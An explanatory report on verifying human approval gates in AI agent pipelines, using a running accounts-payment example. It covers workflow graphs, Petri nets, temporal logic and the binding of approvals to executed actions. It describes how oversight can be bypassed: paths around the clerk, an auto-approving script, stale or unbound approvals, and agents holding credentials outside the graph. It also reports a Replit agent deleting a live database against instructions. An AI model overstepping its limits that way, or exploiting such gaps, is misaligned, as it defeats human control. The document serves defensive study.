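# Can Formal Process Models Guarantee Meaningful Human Sign-off on AI Agents' Actions?

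## AI agents, approval gates and process models

An approval gate is a step where an automated process stops until a person approves or refuses a proposed action. Companies place these gates before AI agents' riskier actions, such as sending money, deleting records or writing to customers. The software around an agent often consists of a fixed set of steps and permitted transitions, so engineers can describe it mathematically and prove statements about every path it might take. For example, they can prove that no payment leaves the company without a person's prior approval. Such a proof is about the order of steps, but people who rely on approval gates usually also want assurance that the person considered the action and would have stopped a bad one.

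### Agents and pipelines

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the AI developer, defines an agent as an AI model that decides for itself how to carry out a task and which tools to use. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs something from a person. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy.

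That pause is the agent's own choice. A developer can also instruct the model never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation, but the model may not follow the instruction. An approval gate is stricter, because the surrounding software withholds the tool until a person answers.

An agent pipeline is a sequence of steps, divided among agents, ordinary software and people, that ends in effects on the world. In a company's accounts department, for example, an agent might read incoming invoices, draft a payment for each one, ask a clerk for approval and send the money once the clerk approves.

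Similar pipelines already handle real money. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* (August 2026), an agent made by the business-software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, in 14 batches, during its first five weeks in production. A person or a separate system must approve the release before the money moves. If each approval covers one batch, it covers about 171 payments on average.

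### What happens at an approval gate

Suppose an invoice for $4,200 arrives from a furniture supplier. The agent extracts the amount, the supplier's name and the account number, and proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run the payment tool with those values. The developers have marked that tool as needing approval, so the call does not run yet. According to *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, the run records an interruption in place of the payment and returns a saved state from which the application can later resume it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the cloud-computing company Cloudflare, describes approval gates that hold a task for months.

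The clerk then receives a request. On n8n, a platform for building automated workflows by connecting steps in a visual editor, the request can arrive by email or in a chat channel. According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, it shows the tool the agent is trying to use and its parameters. Our clerk would see the payment tool, the supplier, the account number and the amount, $4,200. The clerk would see the invoice only if the developers included it in the message.

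If the clerk approves, the tool runs with the values the agent supplied. If the clerk refuses, n8n cancels the action and informs the agent, which may ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. Developers also have to plan for a clerk who never answers. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim waits seven days, then reports that it is escalating to a manager and ends the run with an error.

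The pipeline also records the answer. In Cloudflare's sample audit table, each row holds a workflow identifier, the decision (approved or rejected), the person who decided, the time, and an optional reason. The table has no column for what the approver looked at or for how long. A row therefore records a sign-off, meaning the act of approving, regardless of how much thought went into it.

The software does not require the answer to come from a person. OpenAI's documentation allows "a person or policy" to approve, and its sample code approves every pending call. A real application would replace this teaching sample with a screen where a clerk decides, but the run would resume in the same way.

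### The pipeline as a process model

A process model is a mathematical description of which steps can follow which. It can take the form of a graph, a Petri net or a state machine. For the accounts pipeline a graph is enough, and nine arrows describe it:

- Read invoice → Draft payment
- Draft payment → Ask clerk
- Ask clerk → Clerk approves
- Ask clerk → Clerk refuses
- Clerk refuses → Stop
- Clerk approves → Send money
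- Send money → Paid
- Send money → Transfer failed
- Transfer failed → Stop

The model leaves out the amount, the supplier, the invoice text and everything about the clerk except the answer. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts such graphs from the code of four widely used agent frameworks. The paper defines a workflow graph as a finite set of steps *V* and a set of arrows *E*, where each arrow is a pair of steps. Each step also has a label for its kind, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human approval.

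A trace is one possible run of the process, written as a sequence of steps *v*₀*v*₁…*v*ₙ that begins at the starting step and in which every pair (*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ₊₁) is an arrow in *E*. With the nine arrows above, the accounts pipeline has exactly three complete traces. In the first, the clerk refuses and the run stops. In the second, the clerk approves and the supplier gets the money. In the third, the clerk approves, but the transfer fails and the run stops.

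Some months later the bank's system becomes unreliable and transfers begin to fail. The clerk has already approved these payments, and nobody wants to bother the clerk again because of a network fault. A developer therefore adds a retry branch, which in the model is a single arrow:

- Transfer failed → Send money

The pipeline now has infinitely many traces, since a transfer can fail and start again any number of times. Here is one of them:

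Read invoice, Draft payment, Ask clerk, Clerk approves, Send money, Transfer failed, Send money, Paid.

The agent sent money twice on a single approval from the clerk. This may be harmless, but if the first transfer went through and only the confirmation was lost, the company has paid the supplier twice. The agent may also have read the bank's error message, concluded that the account number was wrong and used a different one the second time. Xavier and colleagues put developers' mistakes first among the threats they consider. They write that defects of this kind arise naturally as people keep revising a workflow, and are hard to find by eye in a large graph.

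To say what is wrong with the retry branch, one needs a rule that the trace breaks. The rule belongs to a class called safety properties, which state that something bad never happens on any trace. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard formal definition. They treat a property *P* as a set of runs, and a program has the property if all of its runs lie in the set. *P* is a safety property if every run σ outside *P* has an identifiable point at which it went irreparably wrong:

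if σ ∉ *P*, then there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σ[1..*i*]β ∉ *P*.

Here σ[1..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of the run. The definition captures what people mean by prior approval. If the money goes out without it, no later step, including a later approval, can make the run compliant.

Whether a check catches this defect depends on how the rule is worded. "No money goes out before the clerk has approved" is a safety property, and the pipeline with the retry branch satisfies it, because on every trace an approval comes before the first transfer and therefore before all later ones. The company presumably had a stricter rule in mind, that no money goes out unless the clerk has approved since the last attempt to send any. The trace above breaks this second rule at its seventh step, but a developer who checked only the first rule would miss the defect. Xavier and colleagues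 list the stricter kind of rule among the requirements that a check of the graph can settle, phrasing it as whether human review must occur between two sensitive actions.

As Schneider pointed out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), removing possible runs from a system never breaks a safety property. Deleting the retry arrow therefore cannot break the approval rule. But a pipeline that never pays anybody also satisfies the rule. That every approved invoice eventually gets paid is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens, and it needs a separate proof.

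### How common approval gates are

Workflow files on platforms such as n8n list steps and the connections between them, so a program can search thousands of files for approval gates. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) did this in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* for 6,003 templates that users had published on n8n, having removed duplicates and templates without working logic. Each template contained at least one component built on a large language model. From every language-model step, the program followed the connections for up to six steps to see whether the model's output could reach an external action, such as an email, a message or a database entry, and recorded the steps in between. It counted only dedicated approval steps or explicit phrases such as "wait for approval" as evidence of a human step, because words like "review" or "confirm" often describe the content of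 a task.

| What lies between the model's output and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human step on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Automatic logic, such as a condition or a format check, but no human step | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing: the output goes straight to the action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The program found no path to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The program could not trace a language-model step | 372 | 6.20% |

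Many of these workflows only draft or summarize text and have little need for an approval gate, so leaving out the last two rows gives a fairer comparison. Of the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output can reach an external action, 3.9% have a human step between the output and the action.

The figure is rough and could be too low or too high. The program will have missed gates with unusual names. It also counted a workflow as human-gated if any path passed through a person, even when another path to an action did not, so the number of workflows with a person on every path may well be smaller than 167. Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had read their paths correctly, but if gates were as rare in that sample as in the full set, the sample contained only five or six. Public templates also include many tutorials and demonstrations, and a company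 that adapts one for its own payments can add a gate. The study shows that the workflows people publish as starting points seldom include an approval gate.

Two of the templates that Tang and colleagues describe in detail resemble the accounts pipeline. One sends content written by a model to a reviewer through Slack or email, with separate branches for approval, rejection and no reply. If there is no reply, the request goes to a manager. The other reads invoices, uses a model to extract the amounts and the vendor, and compares the result with a database of earlier invoices. Only the ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. Retries are also common. The researchers counted 1,854 settings that rerun a step after a failure.

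### What the proof says about the clerk

Suppose the company finds the defect and sends the retry branch back through the clerk, with a new arrow from "Transfer failed" to "Ask clerk". An engineer then proves the stricter rule that, on every trace, "Clerk approves" occurs before the first transfer and between any two consecutive transfers. Suppose also that the proof is correct and the running software matches the model.

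Two clerks working under this arrangement could approve requests in different ways. The first compares the furniture supplier's invoice with the purchase order, checks the account number against the one on file and presses "Approve". The second has forty requests waiting and presses "Approve" as soon as each one appears, which is rubber-stamping, or approving without examining the request. A third clerk might read every request but still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. All three produce the same trace, and their rows in the audit table differ only in the name and the time, so these records don't show how carefully each clerk checked the request. Dual control, a rule that two people must approve each payment, adds a second "approves" step to the trace, but that step doesn't show how carefully the second person checked either.

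The engineer proved that an approval always comes before a payment. The company's auditors, and the supplier whose money is at stake, want to know that the clerk examined this payment and would have refused it had it been wrong. Does the proof also establish that, or at least make it more likely?

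## Verifying that every path to an action passes through a human

How much the engineer's proof establishes depends on the rule the engineer stated and how the software checked it. These checking methods are older than AI agents. In the 1990s companies began to run insurance claims, orders and tax declarations through workflow management systems, programs that pass each case from one task to the next. Users could easily define a procedure that got stuck halfway, so researchers looked for ways to detect these faults before a procedure went into use.

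### Workflow nets and soundness

Many of these researchers used Petri nets, diagrams made of places and transitions. Places hold tokens, and transitions stand for tasks. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The distribution of tokens over the places is the state of the process.

Van der Aalst's *Verification of Workflow Nets* adapts Petri nets to business procedures. A workflow net has one place *i*, where a case begins, and one place *o*, where it ends, and everything else in the net lies on a path from *i* to *o*. In his example of a car insurer's claims procedure, a token in *i* stands for a new claim. One transition splits it into two tokens so that the insurer can check the insurance and contact the garage in parallel. Another transition joins the tokens once both tasks are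 finished, and the insurer then either pays for the damage or sends a rejection letter.

Van der Aalst calls a workflow net sound if it meets three conditions:

- From every state *M* that a case can reach from *i*, it can still reach *o*.
- When a token arrives in *o*, all the other places are empty.
- Every transition can fire in at least one run.

The claims procedure has only seven reachable states, so anyone can check these conditions by hand. For larger nets, van der Aalst proved a shortcut that uses an extended net, with one transition added from *o* back to *i*. The original net is sound exactly when the extended net is live, meaning that every transition can always become possible again, and bounded, meaning that no place can collect an unlimited number of tokens. Petri net tools could already test both properties.

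Such checks find real mistakes. Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, cite a study of more than 2,000 process models in which at least 10% had errors. Among the 604 models in a reference collection from the software company SAP, the share was 20.9%. But they describe soundness as excluding anomalies "that can be detected without domain knowledge". That a payment needs a clerk's approval is domain knowledge, so a sound net can contain a path around the clerk. Here is a small one:

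- *Draft payment* moves the token from *i* to *p*₁.
- *Clerk approves* moves it from *p*₁ to *p*₂.
- *Clerk refuses* moves it from *p*₁ to *o*.
- *Skip review* moves it from *p*₁ to *p*₂.
- *Send money* moves it from *p*₂ to *o*.

Perhaps a developer added *Skip review* so that invoices could be processed during the clerk's holiday. The net has four reachable states, with the single token in *i*, *p*₁, *p*₂ or *o*. From each state, the token can reach *o* with no tokens left elsewhere, and all five transitions can fire. The net is therefore sound, but the run *Draft payment*, *Skip review*, *Send money* pays the supplier without human review.

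These models represent a person's decision as a choice between transitions. In this net, approving and refusing compete for the same token, and either can fire. Van der Aalst made this simplification deliberately, because the decisions of people and applications are not part of the procedure.

### Two checks for a human gate

To find the path around the clerk, a program needs to know which steps involve a person and which steps are sensitive. Agentproof's graphs contain this information. To the steps *V* and arrows *E*, Xavier and colleagues add five more items:

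*G* = (*V*, *E*, κ_V, κ_E, *T*, *v*₀, *V*_f).

The function κ_V assigns each step a kind, such as HUMAN, and κ_E assigns each arrow a kind, such as direct or conditional. *T* lists the tools that each tool step can call, *v*₀ is the starting step, and *V*_f is the set of final steps.

Agentproof has a weak and a strong check for human gates. The weak check passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere:

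there is a *v* ∈ *V* with κ_V(*v*) = HUMAN.

The strong check tests for coverage, which holds for a set *S* of sensitive tools if every path from *v*₀ to a step that calls a tool in *S* goes through a human step.

Suppose the accounts department decides that invoices under $50 don't need the clerk, and a developer adds an arrow from "Draft payment" to "Send money". The weak check still passes, since the clerk's steps remain in the graph. The strong check proceeds as follows:

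1. Delete every human step and all arrows into or out of it. In the accounts pipeline this removes "Ask clerk", "Clerk approves" and "Clerk refuses".
2. Begin at *v*₀, follow the remaining arrows and mark every step they lead to.
3. If a marked step calls a sensitive tool, report the path to it. Otherwise coverage holds.

The search goes from "Read invoice" to "Draft payment" to "Send money", so the check fails and reports this path. Without the new arrow, the search would have stopped at "Draft payment".

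This procedure finds a bypass whenever the graph contains one. Because all human steps are deleted before the search, any path it finds to "Send money" has no human step. If it finds no path, every path to "Send money" in the original graph must pass through a human step. The search visits each step and arrow at most once, so its running time is proportional to |*V*| + |*E*|.

The failure may be a false alarm, since the company wanted small invoices to skip the clerk. The model leaves out amounts, so the program treats the new arrow as open to any invoice, including one for $40,000. Someone has to check that the condition on the branch lets through only small invoices.

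The retry branch, which sends a failed transfer straight back to "Send money", passes the strong check. With the clerk's steps deleted, the search from "Read invoice" stops at "Draft payment" and never gets as far as the retry. This is the correct result for coverage, because every path to "Send money" does go through the clerk once. To find the defect, one has to search the reduced graph again, this time from the steps that follow "Send money". This search reaches "Transfer failed" and then "Send money", which gives the counterexample:

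Send money → Transfer failed → Send money.

If the retry goes back through "Ask clerk" instead, that step is missing from the reduced graph and the second search finds nothing.

Coverage can also hold when the clerk's answer makes no difference. If a developer mistakenly connects "Clerk refuses" to "Send money", every path to the payment still crosses a human step, so the strong check passes and the company pays invoices that its clerk refused. Deleting only "Clerk approves" before the search would expose the error. This works here because approving and refusing are separate steps. If a graph has a single human step with two branches, the program has to delete the approving branch and keep the step.

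### The approval rule in temporal logic

Engineers usually write rules about order in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of steps. Its operators include G ("at every step from now on"), X ("at the next step") and W ("until, or forever"). The prior-approval rule, that no money goes out before the clerk has approved, becomes

¬pay W approve.

In words, no payment happens until an approval does, and if no approval comes, no payment ever happens. The more familiar operator U ("until") would be wrong here because it requires the approval to come eventually, so a run in which the clerk refuses would break the rule.

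The stricter rule, which we can call the fresh-approval rule, requires a new approval before each attempt to send money:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)).

The second half restarts the requirement after every payment. A program can check this formula by turning it into a finite automaton, which reads a trace step by step and stores only its current state. The automaton for the fresh-approval rule has three states. It starts in "closed", and once it enters "violated" it stays there.

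| Current state | After "Clerk approves" | After "Send money" | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Violated | Closed |
| Open | Open | Closed | Open |

The automaton for the prior-approval rule differs in one cell: after "Send money", an open state remains open.

An automaton checks one trace at a time, but the pipeline with the retry branch has infinitely many. The product construction checks them all at once by building a graph in which each node pairs a step with the automaton's state after that step. An arrow leads from one pair to another if the pipeline allows the step and the automaton makes the corresponding move. If no pair with the state "violated" can be reached from the start, no trace breaks the rule. With nine steps and three states, there are at most 27 pairs, however often a transfer fails.

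In the pipeline with the retry branch, a search of the product finds this path:

Suppose an agent reads an invoice, drafts a payment and asks a clerk to approve it. The gate on sending money stays closed until the clerk approves, and it closes again once the agent sends the money. If the transfer fails and the agent sends the money again, the second attempt is a violation because the gate is still closed.

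Under the prior-approval rule, the state would have stayed open after the first transfer, and the search would have found no violation. The table below compares the checks on four versions of the pipeline. To check coverage, the search deletes all three of the clerk's steps.

| Version of the pipeline | Sound | Has a human step | Coverage | Fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nine arrows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
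| Small invoices skip the clerk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Failed transfers go straight back to "Send money" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Clerk refuses" leads to "Send money" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Agentproof includes a product search, but its rule language has only seven forms of rule and is smaller than full temporal logic. Its "until" form does not accept a negated condition such as "no payment", so a developer would have to use coverage for the prior-approval rule. For the retry branch, the developer could use *a* → F *b*, which Agentproof treats as violated when *a* happens twice without *b* in between. With "Send money" for *a* and "Clerk approves" for *b*, this rule catches the double payment. Together with a coverage search that deletes only "Clerk approves", it amounts to the fresh-approval rule.

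Used alone, this form is easy to get wrong. One of the paper's sample policies, "Deploy approval", is `tool:deploy → F tool:approve`. It places the approval after the deployment, and a pipeline that deploys once and never asks anyone for approval satisfies it. A proof that the pipeline follows this policy would be valid, but it would not show that anyone approved the deployment.

Petri nets offer another way to require fresh approval. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, place a net between an agent and its tools, and the software runs a tool call only if the net has the tokens for it. Each approval adds a token to a place, and each execution removes one. If the place starts empty, the net guarantees that

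number of executions ≤ number of approvals

at every point in every run. This follows from the arcs around that one place, so nobody has to search through the states. In the accounts pipeline, the first transfer would use up the clerk's token and the software would refuse the retry. Gu and Zhu contrast this with an "approved" flag that the payment step reads but does not clear. One approval then permits any number of payments, as under the prior-approval rule.

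If the clerk approves two invoices in a row, the counting rule's tokens allow two payments, while the fresh-approval rule's three-state automaton rejects the second payment. An accounts department that pays in batches needs the counting rule. No finite automaton can express that rule for an unlimited number of approvals, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of unused approvals. Neither rule ensures that the money goes to the account the clerk saw. That property, called binding, needs a separate mechanism.

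### Agentproof's results

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, each with 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects. Two of these contained dead ends where a run silently stops, and one, a brainstorming workflow, looped with no way to reach its exit. Ten of the 18 workflows violated a policy that requires a human gate.

The 55% comes from the weak check, which flagged ten workflows that contained no human step at all. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the strong check, so the result doesn't show how often a workflow has a gate with a path around it. It also isn't clear that all ten needed a human step. Xavier and colleagues judged one finding to be a false positive and others to be arguable. Excluding the arguable cases, they calculated a precision of 0.75, which implies three clear violations and six arguable ones.

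The researchers deliberately included known mistakes in the collection, so the share of faulty workflows reflects how many they put in, and neither percentage is an estimate for deployed systems. They acknowledge this and present the figures as a test of whether the tool finds existing defects. It detected all the structural defects they had planted.

They also wrote 15 temporal policies and checked them both by generating ten random runs of each workflow and by searching the product. The product search found one violation that the random runs had missed, an email draft with no human review after it. The largest product had only 24 pairs. To test speed, they generated artificial graphs of up to 5,000 steps, and the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on the largest. These checks are therefore fast enough to run every time a developer changes a workflow.

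*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about real projects. It collected 861 problem reports from 13 open-source agent frameworks and identified 783 as workflow logic bugs. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the steps and arrows alone. The rest depended on what the steps do, as when two parallel branches write to the same variable and one result is lost. These are shares of reported bugs and, like Agentproof's figures, do not show what fraction of workflows is faulty.

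Chen and colleagues then ran their analyzer, APSIS, on more than 40 active open-source projects. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories, and the maintainers fixed or confirmed all of them. In one workflow, a final revision went out without passing "the reviewer", though the description doesn't make clear whether this was a person or a model. In another, two runs stored their identifiers in the same slot, so an approval could resume the wrong run. A coverage check would not have found that bug, because every path in the graph can include an approval even if that approval resumes the wrong run.

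### What the proof assumes

A proof about the graph applies to the running pipeline only if certain components, called the trusted base, work correctly. For Agentproof, Xavier and colleagues include the Python runtime and the extractor, which turns a developer's code into a graph. They also assume that the agent framework runs the graph as its interface describes.

The extractor has to find every step and every arrow. A missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one because it can hide a path that bypasses the clerk, while an extra arrow only adds runs to the model and at worst causes a false alarm. Xavier and colleagues compared the extracted steps and arrows with hand-made answers in 27 small test cases and found no errors. The test cases used simplified code, and the researchers have not measured how well the extractor handles the variety of real projects.

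An extractor can miss an arrow in LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, because a LangGraph step can choose its successor while it runs, with no arrow declared in advance. *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command*, by LangGraph's maker LangChain, tells developers to list the possible successors in an annotation so that the framework can draw the graph. If a developer adds "Send money" as a successor but forgets to update the annotation, an extractor that relies on the drawn graph will miss the new path. APSIS is more cautious and treats any arrow it can't determine in advance as unsafe.

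The graph must also stay unchanged after the engineer checks it. Some frameworks allow a program to add agents or change transitions during a run, and the old proof does not cover the new graph. Xavier and colleagues recommend either checking again after each change or forbidding changes after deployment. They would make the check a required step in the company's release process, but anyone who can edit that process can remove the check.

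An agent may also be able to act outside the graph. If the accounts agent has a shell and the password for the bank's payment service, it can send money without entering the "Send money" step. Preventing this requires what Gu and Zhu call complete mediation, which means that every consequential action goes through the software that enforces the rule. They suggest confining the agent to a sandbox and keeping the passwords in a separate trusted program.

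Complete mediation is one of four assumptions under which they prove that safety in the net carries over to the running system. The other three concern the match between the net and the world, and for each they describe a failure:

- The initial state of the net must be accurate. Otherwise the net could start with an approval that nobody gave.
- Each real action must correspond to the right transition. A faulty interface could treat a command that deletes the live database as one that deletes a test copy.
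- The net must classify dangerous states as forbidden. If its designer forgot about leaked passwords, the proof will not cover them.

Sometimes the graph contains no gate to check. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on binding approvals to actions, notes that many companies handle approvals in an external system that the workflow software does not control. The software then can't require an approval on every path, even if people approve each action elsewhere.

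### A human step that a script answers

All the checks for human gates depend on correct labels. If the extractor fails to label a human step as human, the check raises a false alarm. If it labels an automatic step as human, the search deletes that step and may miss a bypass. For LangGraph, the extractor labels steps partly by name, so a step counts as human if its name contains "human".

Suppose a developer builds the accounts pipeline in LangGraph and calls the approval step "human_review". The step calls `interrupt()`, which saves the run and waits. As LangChain's *Interrupts* explains, the run continues when another program calls the graph again with a value, which `interrupt()` returns to the step. LangChain's examples use `True` for approval. Normally the calling program would show the request to the clerk and pass on the answer. But to test the pipeline overnight, the developer writes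 a script that answers every request with `True`, and the script later ends up in production.

Agentproof would label the step as human because of its name. The weak check and coverage would both pass. If the graph has an approving and a refusing branch, the product search for the fresh-approval rule would find no violation either. Every payment would follow its own approval, as the engineer proved, but no person would have seen any of the payments.

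Relying on names can cause other mistakes. A step called "manager_approval" that waits for a manager would count as a language model call, and the strong check would report a bypass that doesn't exist. LangChain also shows developers how to put the pause inside a tool, such as one that sends email, and then the graph has no separate human step. More seriously, LangGraph allows conditional pauses. A "human_review" step might pause only for amounts above $1,000, and the graph would look the same as if it always paused.

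Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the name test is brittle and list three alternatives, in order of increasing reliability. The extractor could look for LangGraph's markers for a pause before or after a step, it could search the code for calls that wait for input, or developers could declare human steps explicitly. The example in Xavier and colleagues' published software package uses an explicit declaration. Looking for markers would still miss a pause inside a step's code, and a declaration is only as accurate as the developer who writes it. None of these methods would detect the overnight script, because it is outside the graph and the step does pause.

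Closing that gap requires controlling who can answer. Gu and Zhu propose that an approval should take effect only through an authenticated interface, so that the software accepts it from the clerk's account and rejects it from an unknown script. The trusted base then includes the interface, the clerk's password and anything else that could act under the clerk's name. If all of these work, "Clerk approves" in the graph means that someone signed in as the clerk pressed "Approve", but that person may not have opened the invoice.

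## Tying an approval to the action that is carried out

Suppose the company has removed the overnight script, and a real clerk answers every request. One morning the clerk approves a payment of $4,200 to the furniture supplier, to an account ending in 3391. The payment tool is busy, so the request waits in a queue for an hour. Meanwhile a colleague updates the supplier's record. When the tool finally runs, it takes the account number from that record and sends the money to an account ending in 7702, which the clerk never saw. The trace looks like any other successful run:

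Read invoice, Draft payment, Ask clerk, Clerk approves, Send money, Paid.

This trace satisfies coverage and the prior-approval and fresh-approval rules. The steps in the model don't include account numbers, so no rule about their order can distinguish one account from the other. The missing property is binding, which requires the action that runs to be exactly the one the person approved.

European law already requires a payment approval to be tied to the payment that is carried out. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a set of rules for payment providers, requires the code that confirms a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either one invalidates the code.

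Software can do the same with a hash, a short string computed from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash, and finding two payments with the same hash is practically impossible. The approval record stores the hash of the payment the clerk saw. Just before the money leaves, the software hashes the payment it is about to make and compares the result with the stored hash.

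### Approvals that did not match the action

Shipped products have lacked this check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Santos-Grueiro was looking for these failures, so the count doesn't measure how common they are.

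Agent frameworks also differ in how they connect an approval to a tool call. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's component for human review matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenAI's toolkit looks up each decision by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

A refusal must also stop the action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 59 public n8n workflows twice each, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", while intercepting the calls to outside services. The refusal stopped the action in 55 workflows, but the other four carried it out anyway. Three never tested the answer, and the fourth entered its rejection branch and then wrote "Approved" as the status. All four contained a human gate and passed a check for one.

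### The guarded-commit design

*Guarded Commits*, from October 2026, describes a way to make the final step depend on a matching approval. It begins with the credential, the password or token that the outside service accepts. Before agents, the person who approved a code change typically also held the login used to carry it out. Now an agent may hold that login while the person reviews the change in another program, in which case nothing forces the agent to wait for approval.

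*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but one credential gave access to both the test system and the live one.

Under credential confinement, only a small program called the commit adapter holds the credential. In the accounts pipeline, the agent can ask the adapter to pay the supplier, but it has no bank password of its own. The furniture payment would go through five steps:

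1. A trusted program, the transaction manager, opens a transaction. It notes which version of the company's approval policy is in force, say version 12, and how many entries the approval ledger contains, say 8,040. These values stay fixed for this payment.
2. A validator reads the plan and works out which human step each path to "Send money" must include.
3. The software assembles an evidence snapshot, which here might contain the invoice, the purchase order, the account on file and the proposed payment. It stores each item under a hash of its content, so that any later change is detectable. The clerk's screen must display these stored items.
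4. The clerk approves, edits or rejects the payment. The software adds the decision to the ledger together with the clerk's identity and credentials, the time, the policy version and the hashes. The ledger is append-only, so programs can add entries but can't alter old ones.
5. The adapter compares the ledger entry with the payment it is about to send. It pays only if four conditions hold.

The first condition is that the run followed a path in the validated plan and that the path included the right kind of approval. The adapter checks this using the trusted software's report of the steps taken, because the language model might report them wrongly. If the company requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000, a clerk's approval on that branch does not count. Our $4,200 payment meets this condition because the clerk approved it, as the policy requires.

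The second condition is that the clerk decided under the same policy version and ledger state that the transaction manager recorded at the start. Both records show policy version 12 and 8,040 ledger entries. An approval given under version 11 would not meet this condition.

Next, the adapter hashes the payment and compares the result with the hash in the ledger entry. This third condition catches the changed account. The clerk approved a payment to the account ending in 3391, but the pending payment is to the one ending in 7702, so the hashes differ and the adapter blocks the transfer. If the clerk instead corrects the amount from $4,200 to $4,020, the entry stores separate hashes of the original payment, the edit and the result, and the adapter will send only the result.

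The fourth condition applies when the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule. Here the clerk looked at this payment, so that condition requires no further check. With the original account number, all four conditions hold and the adapter sends the money.

The design also deals with the failed transfer that paid the supplier twice. If the bank's system doesn't respond, the adapter retries with a key derived from the hash of the ledger entry. A bank that supports such keys can recognize the retry as the same payment, but if the bank ignores them, the supplier may still get paid twice.

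The comparison covers only what the company puts into the hash. If the payment record contains the supplier's name but no account number, and the payment tool looks up the account later, the hashes will match even if the money goes to the wrong account. The hashes will also match if the wrong account number was already in the request when the clerk approved it.

### Changes that the hash does not cover

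An approval can go out of date even if the payment stays the same. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an invoice whose vendor goes on a blocklist after the application that handles it has approved payment. The amount and the account are unchanged, so a hash of the payment still matches. Deng and colleagues tested a similar case in Agno, an agent framework. They approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account, then let another payment use up the reserve. The transfer went ahead in all four runs with each of three models.

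One remedy is to tie the approval to the facts it was based on. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents software that ties a user's confirmation to the exact proposal and to a revision number for the relevant records, and accepts each confirmation only once. Santos-Grueiro adds that the final check and the action must form one indivisible operation. Otherwise, someone could withdraw approval for a payment after the check, and the payment would still go through.

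Actions can also have effects that the request doesn't mention. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database is set up to insert a notification whenever that happens, but the application never approved a notification. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes *A* with the observed changes *E*:

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

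*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; insert notification}

EffectMatch holds back the database changes and makes them permanent only if its record of *E* is complete and *E* = *A*. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect change the researchers introduced. But the software can't undo a bank transfer once the bank has accepted it, and can only halt the steps that follow.

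### Proving that approvals match actions

Binding is a safety property, since no later step can repair a payment to the wrong account, and researchers have proved it for particular systems. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. A reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call. Let Π be the set of permits issued so far and *U* the set of used ones. A protected call *c* can run only if there is a permit *p* with

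*p* ∈ Π \ *U* and signature(*p*) = signature(*c*),

where the signature consists of the operation and its exact arguments. The software moves *p* into *U* before it runs the tool.

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Π and *U* both start empty. Issuing a permit only adds a new one to Π, running a call moves one matching permit into *U*, and no step removes a permit from *U*. So every protected call has a matching permit that was issued earlier and is used for no other call. This holds even when the tool fails, so a retry would need a new approval. If someone edits a message after the reviewer approves it, the old permit no longer works.

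Like the proofs about coverage, this one assumes complete mediation. It also assumes that only a trusted source issues permits. Shivakumar and colleagues list the reviewer among the trusted parts of the system. The software checks that a permit exists and uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

### How the guarded-commit design was tested

*Guarded Commits* reports tests of separate parts of the design. In one, the validator correctly classified all 999 artificial plans, some intact and others with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of approval or an approval on only some of the paths. None of the plans contained loops, so a retry branch like the one in the accounts pipeline would first have to be written out as a finite sequence of attempts.

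They also converted 271,035 records of past human decisions into the ledger format. The records came from code review, the translation of Wikipedia articles and a writing assistant. For the 252,386 records that included the text or code the person had decided on, replaying them reproduced the stored hash every time. This shows that the ledger can preserve what a decision was about, but it doesn't test whether the adapter would stop a bad payment.

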